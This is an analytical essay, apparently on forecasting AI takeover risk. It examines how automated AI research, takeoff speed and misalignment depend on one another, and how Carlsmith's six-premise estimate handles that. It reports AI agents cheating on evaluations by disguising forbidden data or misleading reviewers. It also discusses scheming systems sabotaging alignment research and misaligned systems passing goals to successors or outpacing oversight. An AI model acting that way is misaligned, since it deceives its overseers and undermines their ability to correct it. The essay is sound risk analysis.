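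The volume of automated work makes it difficult to go back to human review. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, where around 10,000 AI agents produced 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in 88 hours. One person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through it. A computer can check a finished proof without anyone reading all that text, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether an AI system has the intended goals. Reviewers who can't keep up have to approve work they don't fully understand or pass it to another AI system.

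Review also becomes harder as the delegated tasks become more abstract. A person can check an AI system's code against a specification, but to review its choice of research questions, they have to judge whether the choice was good, often knowing less about the alternatives than the system does. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent, so the figure doesn't show how much the agent influenced them.

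The greatest danger comes when AI systems help train and test their successors. A misaligned system could pass on its goals or make a successor's misalignment harder to find, and the successor could then do the same with greater ability. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle. They report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. But the cycle needs a misaligned system to start it. If the first automated researchers have the intended goals, they might improve alignment verification instead.

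Human review is part of both chains, because the people who check the work also slow it down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, by which the steps nobody has sped up limit how fast the whole process can go. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing all of that waiting would let a session finish up to five times as fast. Much of the waiting is probably for instructions rather than safety review, but a person giving instructions also has a chance to notice that something has gone wrong.

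A company that takes people out of the research process therefore gains speed and loses a check through the same decision. Competition pushes companies towards that decision, and the pressure grows as automation speeds up everything else, because the human steps then take up a larger share of the total time. This link is a stronger reason to expect positive dependence than separate explanations for speed and weaker oversight. It also suggests some dependence even among futures that all contain automated research, because in some of them companies keep people involved, move more slowly and catch more problems, while in others they do the opposite.

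### Separating automation from speed

Some of these effects would occur even if automation didn't speed up AI progress. If AI systems review one another's work and choose the research questions, people lose opportunities to find problems and, according to Chan and colleagues, may also lose the expertise to recognise them. Pistillo and colleagues say their concerns don't depend on an intelligence explosion. The volume of work to check can also grow without a matching increase in progress. For example, a company can run ten times as many AI researchers without getting ten times as much progress.

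Other effects come only from speed. Cunningham and colleagues note that sudden increases in capability would leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. People don't react faster when research accelerates. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the activity they cover. At today's pace, a week contains about 2% of a year's progress. If progress were ten times as fast, a week would contain nearly a fifth of what is now a year's progress, and a problem could affect much more research before anyone looked at it.

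Responses can be slow even when detection is quick. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of alerts would cause longer delays. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that generates 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to review them all, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

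The two kinds of effect enter the calculation in different places. In the earlier version of the illustration where speed directly affects misalignment, automated research adds 25 percentage points to the probability of misalignment at either speed, and a fast takeoff adds another 10. Automated research also makes a fast takeoff 50 points more likely, which adds an average of 5 points to the probability of misalignment and brings the total effect of automated research to 30 points.

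A forecaster who believed only in the speed effect would remove the 25 points. If the separate probabilities stayed at 35%, the joint probability would be about 14.5% and the correction factor about 1.19, compared with 1.44 with both effects. The 50% for misalignment with automated research already includes the effect of speed, so adding the 10 points to it would count that effect twice.

Companies might automate most of their research and speed up progress only modestly, perhaps because compute limits them. D doesn't occur in such a future, but oversight is still weaker. The more likely this future is, the higher b₀ (the probability of misalignment without D) becomes, which reduces b₁ − b₀. Evidence that automation weakens oversight therefore supports a large b₁ − b₀ only if it shows that oversight is worse in the futures where automation also speeds up progress.

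### Evidence from 2026

The most direct evidence on d is Anthropic's index of its own research, which places AI research and development work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI systems do large pieces of work under close human direction. At level 4, they complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic describes this level as Claude "leading". The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Chan and colleagues date the start of the rise to March. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, and Anthropic says none of the work it measured is fully autonomous.

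That is a very large change in how companies do research in only six months, but it doesn't measure how fast the research advances. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the work that Claude doesn't lead may include the most important decisions. The average could also understate automation in some areas, because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, AI systems could already lead every task in one line of research while people remain involved in most others.

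OpenAI instead counts effort, reporting that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents for each human workday in November 2026, which again doesn't show how much the agents achieved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that delegation is speeding up the company's work, but that AI systems can't yet design and develop their own successors without people and might never do so. All this evidence should raise a forecaster's probability that AI systems will do most AI research, but it doesn't give a number for d, because D also requires a substantial acceleration.

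METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring that acceleration. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that internal AI systems were probably contributing. METR did not attribute the whole increase to AI. Acceleration is also most likely to appear first on narrow tasks like these. The published assessment leaves out most of the decisive evidence, which limits how far outsiders can check it. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

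A forecaster's response should depend on how much acceleration they count as substantial. If a doubling is enough and AI caused most of this one, D may already be true at one company. The forecaster's d would then be close to 1, leaving almost nothing to correct. If they require a fivefold acceleration, the finding raises d but leaves plenty of uncertainty. Two forecasters could therefore interpret the same assessment the same way and still enter very different values of d and different effects for D.

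Staff surveys are weaker evidence of acceleration. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR said the survey behind the argument provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems including its sample size and question framing. It also objected that the argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The fourfold productivity gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is self-reported too, which is another reason to treat their 9% as a rough guide.

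The evidence on misalignment is mostly about how companies supervise their systems. Chan and colleagues say recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, but don't say how much harder. The review figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show how little people look at, not how many serious problems they miss. These findings support a positive b₁ − b₀ without indicating whether it is 3 points or 30.

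Pistillo and colleagues propose a more useful measurement, in which a company would plant known flaws throughout its AI systems' work and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published one for the people who review what the monitors flag. Even with that miss rate, a forecaster would still have to estimate how often training produces dangerous goals, and how many of the same flaws people would have missed if they had done the research themselves.

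## Reasons the dependence could be weak or negative

AI systems that can do AI research can also work on alignment. If automation helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, it could make a fast takeoff more likely and misalignment less likely. Multiplying their separate probabilities would then overestimate their joint probability.

### Shared returns to research labour

The best argument for a negative link comes from a September 2025 discussion in the LessWrong comments on Raemon (2025), *The title is reasonable*. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, had made a rough estimate of the risk. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, replied that if capabilities research has diminishing returns, safety research probably does too.

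If each advance in capabilities takes much more work than the last, takeoff is slow, but the same obstacles probably slow alignment research too. If a little research labour produces large advances, takeoff is fast, but alignment also takes less work.

Greenblatt suggested that progress in both capabilities and safety research depends on how well theory and small experiments predict the behaviour of large systems. If they predict it well, a shortage of compute slows capabilities research less, and researchers can develop safety methods on small models and expect them to work on bigger ones. Lifland thought that much alignment work using ordinary machine-learning methods would succeed or fail along with capabilities work for this reason.

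Greenblatt mostly agreed, and acknowledged that his estimate had left the correlation out. But he gave a reason for the opposite correlation, which Lifland accepted. Intelligence might have a small, simple core that someone could discover largely from first principles, and Greenblatt thought alignment would be harder in that case. Capabilities could jump soon after the discovery, so takeoff would be fast. Researchers would have had little chance to study systems of intermediate ability, and safety methods developed for the older systems might not work on the new ones.

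Whether a fast takeoff is evidence of easy or hard alignment depends on why it is fast. A simple core could also produce a fast takeoff without automated research, if people found it themselves. The two premises would then occur together among the futures without D, and the shared-cause formula doesn't count this association.

### Difficulty and outcome

Lifland's argument is about how much work alignment takes, but the misalignment premise depends on whether anyone finishes that work in time. Even if alignment takes less work when takeoff is fast, misalignment could still be more likely, because people and AI systems would do less of that work before AI became vastly superhuman.

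Suppose a company spends 5% of its research labour on alignment, the share Greenblatt considered, and the rest on capabilities. Alignment then gets one year of work for every 19 on capabilities. The table compares a slow takeoff with three fast ones in which capabilities research is ten times as productive. Labour is in researcher-years, most of them worked by AI systems.

| | Capabilities labour before AI is vastly superhuman | Alignment labour by then | Alignment labour required | Available ÷ required |
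|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 19 million | 1 million | 800,000 | 1.25 |
| Fast, alignment 4 times easier | 1.9 million | 100,000 | 200,000 | 0.5 |
| Fast, alignment 10 times easier | 1.9 million | 100,000 | 80,000 | 1.25 |
| Fast, alignment 20 times easier | 1.9 million | 100,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 |

When capabilities research needs a tenth as much labour, alignment research also gets a tenth as much, because its share is fixed. If alignment is only four times easier, the company succeeds in the slow takeoff and fails in the fast one. If alignment is ten times easier, the speed of takeoff makes no difference. The fast takeoff is safer only if alignment is more than ten times easier. Shared returns alone can therefore remove the dependence between the premises, but reversing it requires alignment to gain more than capabilities.

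The labour count also leaves out human review and long experiments, which take the same calendar time however productive the AI researchers are, so fast takeoffs are probably more dangerous than the table indicates. On the other hand, the company could shift more of its labour to alignment. In the case where alignment is four times easier, raising alignment's share from 5% to 10% would provide about 211,000 years of work, just over the 200,000 needed.

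Commenters in the same discussion disagreed about whether alignment could keep up with capabilities. Greenblatt gave the example of a million AI systems, each somewhat smarter than a human, working on alignment for 100 years. Another commenter, habryka, thought companies were very unlikely to get that much work from such systems unless the companies paused or slowed down. Greenblatt disagreed with "very unlikely", but said he had underestimated how hard it might be for even reasonably aligned AI systems to make alignment keep up, and he expected to raise his estimate of the risk.

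### When the correlation makes estimates more extreme

Lifland also claimed that shared returns should push a forecaster's probability of success towards 0 or 1. If slow takeoffs come with hard problems, the extra time partly offsets the extra difficulty. Futures then cluster around the average case, so forecasters should become more confident in whichever outcome they expect in that case.

A simple model shows when this holds. Measure the alignment labour available and the labour required in powers of ten, and call the difference between them the margin. A margin of +1 means ten times as much labour as the problem needs, and a negative margin means failure. Suppose that both quantities are normally distributed on this scale with a standard deviation of 1, and that a slower takeoff means more labour. If m is the average margin and ρ is the correlation between labour available and labour required,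 then

P(failure) = Φ(−m / √(2 − 2ρ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| | Correlation (ρ) | Failure if the average margin is +1 | Failure if the average margin is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoffs go with hard problems | 0.5 | 16% | 84% |
| No relation | 0 | 24% | 76% |
| Fast takeoffs go with hard problems | −0.5 | 28% | 72% |

Lifland's claim holds in the top row. The standard deviation of the margin falls from 1.41 to 1, so the optimist's probability of failure drops from 24% to 16% and the pessimist's rises from 76% to 84%. If fast takeoffs are correlated with hard problems, as they would be if intelligence had a simple core, the standard deviation rises to 1.73 and both estimates move towards 50%.

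A pessimist who comes to believe that fast takeoffs tend to come with hard problems should therefore lower their overall probability of misalignment, from 76% to 72%. All of the reduction comes from slow takeoffs, which now tend to have easy problems. If a fast takeoff means one with less labour than average, the joint probability of a fast takeoff and misalignment rises slightly, from about 47% to 49%. In the earlier figures, both separate probabilities stayed at 35%. Here the forecaster fixes the distributions of labour and difficulty, which determine the separate probability of misalignment.

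In all three rows, failure is more likely when there is less labour. Even if slow takeoffs tend to coincide with hard problems, an optimist should expect failure 28% of the time if labour is a tenth of its average and 4% of the time if it is ten times its average. With a correlation of −0.5, the figures are 72% and 0.2%. So Lifland's correlation weakens the dependence between a fast takeoff and misalignment but doesn't reverse it.

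More available labour can go with a higher chance of failure only if the labour required varies more than the labour available. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the standard deviation of the labour required must be more than twice that of the labour available. If it is three times as large, an optimist should expect failure 28% of the time when available labour is ten times below average and 42% of the time when it is ten times above. Failure is more likely in the second case because a slow takeoff, though it provides more labour, is also evidence of a much harder problem.

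That isn't absurd, because nobody knows how much work alignment takes. Greenblatt later guessed that 20 years of work by 100,000 AI systems would remove most of the risk, which is a fiftieth of the total in his example of a million systems. He said that a fivefold difference in the years and a tenfold difference in the number of systems were within his margin of error. But estimates of how much labour a takeoff would allow are also very uncertain, and a reversal requires one uncertainty to be much larger than the other and the correlation to be fairly strong.

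### Automating alignment research

If AI systems took over capabilities research and left alignment to people, alignment research would have far less labour than capabilities research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) calls this a recipe for disaster unless alignment turns out to need little work or developers hold back substantially. He proposes aiming first for AI systems that can safely do all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. These systems, with human help, would then work out how to align more capable ones.

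Carlsmith argues that building an aligned AI alignment researcher is no harder than having people work out how to align a superintelligence directly. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build an aligned researcher, which is probably much easier. He also expects AI systems capable of escaping human control to be capable of expert alignment research. So there should be a period before a loss of control when someone has systems that could do the work, though that person may be unable to get the systems to do it safely.

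AIs doing alignment research might cheat on their evaluations or produce work that people don't know how to judge. They might be scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of their own, and sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas. Even if none of this happens, there may be too little time, or the company may put too little computing power and staff into alignment. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but he finds failure at any of these points plausible.

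He is most optimistic about empirical alignment research, where experiments show whether an idea works, as in ordinary science. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where people can often check an argument only by thinking about it. He hopes that automated empirical research can produce better ways to check conceptual research.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), shows how far automated empirical alignment research has come. It tested how well agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could mitigate ten failures: deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks, obedience to instructions hidden in data, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) and concealing uncertainty.

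Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and trained a small open model with it for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents could build on each other's results, but they couldn't see the test questions or copy behaviour from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

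For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a safety benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This supports the idea that small experiments can be a good guide to larger systems, although the jump to vastly superhuman AI would be far bigger. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model's scores and perfect ones.

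For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents working for that long cost about $130 in model use, excluding processors, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

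The comparison gives the agents an advantage because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that agents can supply promising methods at a scale people can't match, not that agents are better researchers.

They also tested whether a model could align a slightly more capable one, which is closer to what a takeoff would require. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But Claude Sonnet 5 had optimised for this same audit, which covered only those failures.

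The study shows that automation can supply a lot of cheap labour for alignment problems that have good benchmarks. This labour lowers b₁, the probability of misalignment with D, but it is also available for capabilities research. If the company keeps the same split between the two, automation mostly makes everything happen sooner. It reduces the risk if AI systems are relatively better at alignment research than at capabilities research, or if the company gives alignment a larger share of the labour.

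### Worse feedback for safety research

AI systems may be worse at alignment research than at capabilities research because alignment is harder to test. Capabilities researchers can train a model, measure its performance, change the training and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply.

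In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system with strong but misleading evidence that it was safe, even if no AI system had tried to sabotage the research. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here the experiment that exposes the mistake might be deploying a dangerous system.

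Some of the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give also apply to human research. Poor feedback makes misalignment more likely with or without automation, so it increases b₁ − b₀ only if automation makes the feedback worse. They think it would. Training AI systems on human approval teaches them to produce work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, or rely on arguments that no human can follow.

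Errors in automated research may also be more strongly correlated, because copies of one model share their training. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by automated researchers, each giving evidence that the next system isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, they can all be wrong at once, much like Dung and Mai's ten safety techniques. A tenfold increase in alignment labour could then add little safety, even if it produced ten times as many papers.

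Chen and colleagues avoided most of these problems by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure, but they warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour to train. More serious failures might appear only after an AI system has been working for days, so each experiment would be slow. Chen and colleagues think alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

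Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some disguised forbidden training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. The researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so we can infer little from the low rate about agents that would.

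Rohin Shah, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, questioned whether the gap in feedback would last. He agreed that capabilities research has better feedback now, mainly because its researchers can work with existing systems while alignment researchers are often waiting for future ones. But he expected this difference to matter much less by the time AI systems can take over alignment research, because capabilities research would then also involve long projects and results that are hard to judge. A company that couldn't get good judgement from its AI systems would therefore struggle with both kinds of research. Carlsmith makes a similar point, but adds that mistakes in alignment may have worse consequences.

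Greenblatt replied that scheming is harder to study because a scheming system tries to avoid detection. Shah answered that many kinds of alignment research don't need a real schemer, since researchers can study the inner workings of ordinary models or test safeguards on models deliberately made malicious. Another commenter, Buck, doubted whether such progress would reduce the danger from real schemers.

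Greenblatt also argued that equal feedback wouldn't remove the risk. If automated safety research goes badly wrong in 10% of futures while capabilities research continues, and the reverse happens in another 10%, the second group doesn't cancel the AI takeover risk added by the first. Slower capabilities research might still give safety researchers more time. Shah thought these numbers were much too high, because whatever ruined one kind of research would probably ruin the other.

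The evidence for worse feedback comes from current research, while Shah's reply is a prediction about research that doesn't exist yet, so a forecaster can't easily count on a large relative gain for alignment. If Shah is right, automation helps alignment and capabilities about equally, which would make the dependence weak but not negative.

### Whether extra time reduces risk

Someone who thinks extra time would barely change the odds of solving alignment, either because it is easy or because it is intractable, has less reason to link a fast takeoff to misalignment.

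*Success without dignity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that aligning roughly human-level AI systems could plausibly be cheap and easy or "fiendishly hard". If it is easy, developers could align most such systems even in a hurry. But the essay treats keeping AI aligned beyond human level as a further challenge, and a fast takeoff would leave less time for that stage.

Soares, commenting on Raemon's post, doubted that large amounts of work by weaker AI systems would add up to a solution. He also doubted that finding a problem lets people fix it, or that people can tell when alignment research is on the right track. In his view, what developers learn from systems whose failures they can survive won't be enough for them to get the first truly dangerous system right.

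A related argument is that the worst problems don't show up in tests on weaker systems, so another year of testing wouldn't find them. On this view, extra time is useful only for other kinds of work, such as developing theory that explains what happens inside a model. AI systems might not help much with that theory until they are also good enough at capabilities research to start a fast takeoff.

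A forecaster can conclude that extra time is worthless only if they are nearly certain that at least one fatal problem would remain afterward. Someone who sees even a 10% chance that another year would reveal the last such problem should think a slower takeoff somewhat safer, provided people could then fix what they found. AI systems could also speed up alignment research for some time before they could do all of it.

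People who think alignment is easy and people who think it is intractable both expect extra time to change the probability of misalignment by few percentage points, but their correction factors can differ greatly. Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 35% and adds three points to the probability of misalignment. This raises an optimist's estimate from 1% to 4%, giving a correction factor of about 1.95, and a pessimist's from 96% to 99%, giving a factor of only 1.02. An optimist can ignore the dependence only if the small remaining risk does not depend on takeoff speed.

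Extra time may also affect the probability of other premises. A government that needs two years to negotiate a pause can't do so in a six-month takeoff, even if those two years would not have helped alignment.

### The running illustration with the sign reversed

Suppose automated research helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. In the running illustration, D still raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 10% to 60%, but it lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to 20%. The counts in 10,000 futures are then as follows.

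| | With D | Without D | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Fast takeoff | 3,000 | 500 | 3,500 |
| Misalignment | 1,000 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| Both | 600 | 250 | 850 |

The separate probabilities are still 35%, but the joint probability is 8.5% instead of 16%, and the correction factor is about 0.69. A forecaster who learns that takeoff was fast should lower their probability of misalignment from 35% to about 24%, because the speed is evidence that automated researchers have been working on alignment too.

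If a fast takeoff also adds ten points to the probability of misalignment within each state of D, as in the earlier version, and the averages stay at 20% and 50%, the joint probability rises to 10.15% and the factor to 0.83. If it added about 23 points, the factor would return to 1, and the forecaster would see no overall dependence even though automated research and speed both had large effects on misalignment.

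A negative link between two premises also doesn't mean that an estimate with more premises is too high. Automated research might help alignment but leave governments and companies less able to respond. If the probability that the human response fails is again 60% with D and 30% without it, the factor for all three premises is 0.79. With five premises, the last three of which have these same probabilities, the factor is 1.22, so the estimate is too low.

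Many forecasters will be unsure which way automated research affects misalignment. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to add or remove 30 points should average the joint probabilities of 16% and 8.5%, which gives 12.25%, the same as the simple product. Someone who thinks the harmful effect is three times as likely as the helpful one gets about 14.1% and a correction factor of 1.15.

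## Whether published estimates already include the dependence

If an estimate already uses conditional probabilities, a correction factor would count the dependence twice. The best-known stage-based estimate of AI risk uses conditional probabilities throughout, so it includes the dependence to the extent that its author applied the conditions when setting each probability.

### Carlsmith's six premises

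In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. He focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

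| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
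| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published his estimate of about 5% in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises.

His explanations show that he used the conditions. He writes that the probability of premise 4 "goes up a lot" once he assumes premises 2 and 3, because people would then probably be building misaligned systems and be tempted to deploy them. On premise 5, he thinks the situation would look dire if misaligned systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage.

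Carlsmith gives the size of one adjustment in a footnote. In a shorter version of the argument, he drops the premise about incentives and lowers the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 35%. He reasons that without strong incentives, fewer misaligned systems would look attractive enough to deploy. Since he gives strong incentives an 80% chance, the two figures imply that premise 3 has a 15% probability when incentives are weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). His 5.1% estimate already includes the correction factor for this pair of premises, which is 40/35, or about 1.14.

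Other premises are hard to judge without their conditions. To estimate whether power-seeking will end in disempowerment, for example, a forecaster must first imagine some power-seeking. If Carlsmith fully conditioned each premise on the earlier ones, his 5.1% is already the joint probability. Multiplying it by 3.89, the running illustration's factor for six premises, would then wrongly raise it to 20%.

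The shorter version also shows how rough the figures are. Its three premises have probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Because it doesn't require strong incentives, it covers every catastrophe in the longer version and possibly others, so its probability should be at least the longer version's 5.1%. Carlsmith rounds both results to about 5% and calls his numbers unstable. The discrepancy is small, but it could easily mask a dependence that changes the estimate by half a percentage point.

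### Where takeoff speed enters

Carlsmith doesn't mention takeoff in any of his six premises. He distinguishes five possibilities: a fast takeoff, a takeoff faster than one would expect from past trends, a takeoff that leaves a single actor far ahead, an intelligence explosion in which AI-driven feedback loops produce explosive growth, and a single system repeatedly improving itself. Takeoff could be fast, for example, while following past trends and involving no feedback loop. He thinks each of these could make an important difference, but that serious risks can arise without any of them, so he assumes none.

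His 5.1% therefore covers both fast and slow takeoffs. Adding "takeoff is fast" as a seventh premise, with a probability of 35%, would give 1.8%. But that would be an estimate of a narrower outcome, a catastrophe that follows a fast takeoff, and it would be right only if takeoff speed did not affect the probabilities of the other six premises.

Carlsmith thinks speed matters, mainly because it affects whether people can correct misaligned systems after deploying them. He expects weaker systems to misbehave first, in ways that people can contain and learn from, and calls these incidents warning shots. Researchers and governments have less time to act on the first warning shots if highly capable systems follow soon after.

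He mentions automated AI research when discussing the laws, recalls and safety standards that might follow serious incidents. He writes that these could fail if capabilities escalate very rapidly, and gives the increasing automation of AI development as an example of what could cause such rapid growth. People would then have less time to fix problems, society would be in greater upheaval, and a lead of a few months could give one actor a much larger advantage. He calls the plausibility of such scenarios "a very open question".

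These considerations bear on premises 4 and 5. One of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting premise 4 is that he expects warning shots beforehand. He also says that disempowerment is far from inevitable after a trillion dollars of damage, especially if takeoff is slower, so he considered takeoff speed when he judged the later premises. But he gives no probability for automated research or for a fast takeoff, and he doesn't say whether assuming the earlier premises made either seem more likely.

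Suppose premise 5 has a probability of 66% if takeoff is fast and 26% if it isn't. A 35% chance of a fast takeoff then gives premise 5 an overall probability of 40%, which is Carlsmith's figure. But in the running illustration, learning of misalignment raises the chance of a fast takeoff to about 46%. That raises the probability of premise 5 to about 44% and the final estimate from 5.1% to 5.7%. A forecaster could therefore correctly ask how likely premise 5 is in a world with misaligned systems, but still answer using 35% instead of 46% as the chance of a fast takeoff.

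### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith, citing Yudkowsky on the multiple-stage fallacy, lists three ways an estimate like his could go wrong. Forecasters may find it hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each additional premise lowers the result. And the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false.

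Only the failure to update concerns dependence. Suppose six premises are independent and each has a true probability of 95%. The probability that all six hold is 74%. A forecaster who never goes above 80% would get at most 26%, which is far too low even though the correction factor for dependence is 1.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, someone might deploy a misaligned system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive to.

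It can be hard to tell whether a forecaster has failed to update or is reluctant to give high probabilities. If several unlikely things have already happened for the same reason, the next one may have a probability of 95% or more, but a cautious forecaster might stop at 80%. A shared cause doesn't always justify such high probabilities, though. In the running illustration, each further premise has a probability of only 60% even when automated research is certain.

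None of this counts against the chain rule, which is a theorem. If the product is wrong, at least one input is wrong, or the premises don't cover every way the outcome could happen. Using fewer premises doesn't necessarily help. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and Carlsmith points out that someone who forecasts a catastrophe directly, or in very few steps, may overlook how many.

### Soares's criticism and Carlsmith's replies

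Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk is at least 5% but thought that figure much too low. He suspected that it resulted largely from the number of premises. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each premise will give probabilities near 50%, so six premises produce an estimate of about 1.6% and three produce 12.5%, with Carlsmith's 5% in between.

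Carlsmith's three-premise and six-premise versions both gave about 5%. If the number of steps had driven the result, the shorter version should have come out several times higher. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he already knew the longer version's answer and acknowledged that he had got used to thinking in terms of its six premises.

Soares gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the gap as a sign that he hadn't fully allowed for the fallacy. Rounding could explain some of the gap, because Soares chose the six figures to the nearest five points. Splitting a 95% premise into two equally probable steps requires about 97.5% for each, and rounding both down to 95% gives only 90%.

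Dependence explains little of the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. Even if Soares's three figures were separate probabilities, the joint probability could not exceed 85%, the lowest of them, so correcting for dependence would raise his estimate by a factor of at most 1.11. Their estimates differ by 20 percentage points on whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070, by 60 points on the difficulty of alignment, and by 75 points on whether misaligned systems would cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith thought the main reason for the disagreement was that he gave more weight to optimistic answers on many questions, including how easy alignment is, how fast takeoff will be and how competently society will respond.

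However, Soares wrote that if events have already followed the first one or two surprising stages on a list, some underlying force probably connects all the stages, so the forecaster should give the later stages much higher probabilities. The running illustration makes the same kind of update when observing both a fast takeoff and misalignment raises the probability of automated research from 50% to 94%.

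But Soares didn't have automated research in mind as the cause of this dependence. He expected the most dangerous period to have begun by the time AI contributes much to AI research. Automation might determine whether that period lasts three months or three years, but he thought this would matter much less than how well people had prepared. An estimate can therefore include strong dependence between its premises while attributing very little of it to automated research.

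Carlsmith agreed with the general point but wanted forecasters to turn such a force into a premise. In Silver's forecast about Donald Trump, for example, the forecaster could estimate how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, and then how likely he was to win if he was and if he wasn't. Carlsmith's candidates for a shared force included a fast or concentrated takeoff, general incompetence in society, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is broadly right about AI.

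He also thought that some arguments do require several unrelated things to happen. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and, soon afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone assessing this should multiply the small probabilities, although winning the lottery would be a reason to take whoever made the prediction more seriously.

Carlsmith's original 5% estimate might not include all the dependence. The clearest sign is his remark, about premise 5, that he was considering a revision to reflect a greater correlation between worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses all power. Soares had argued that few AI systems would be able to cause that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. If capabilities grew quickly, they might pass from the first level to the second before anyone had time to react.

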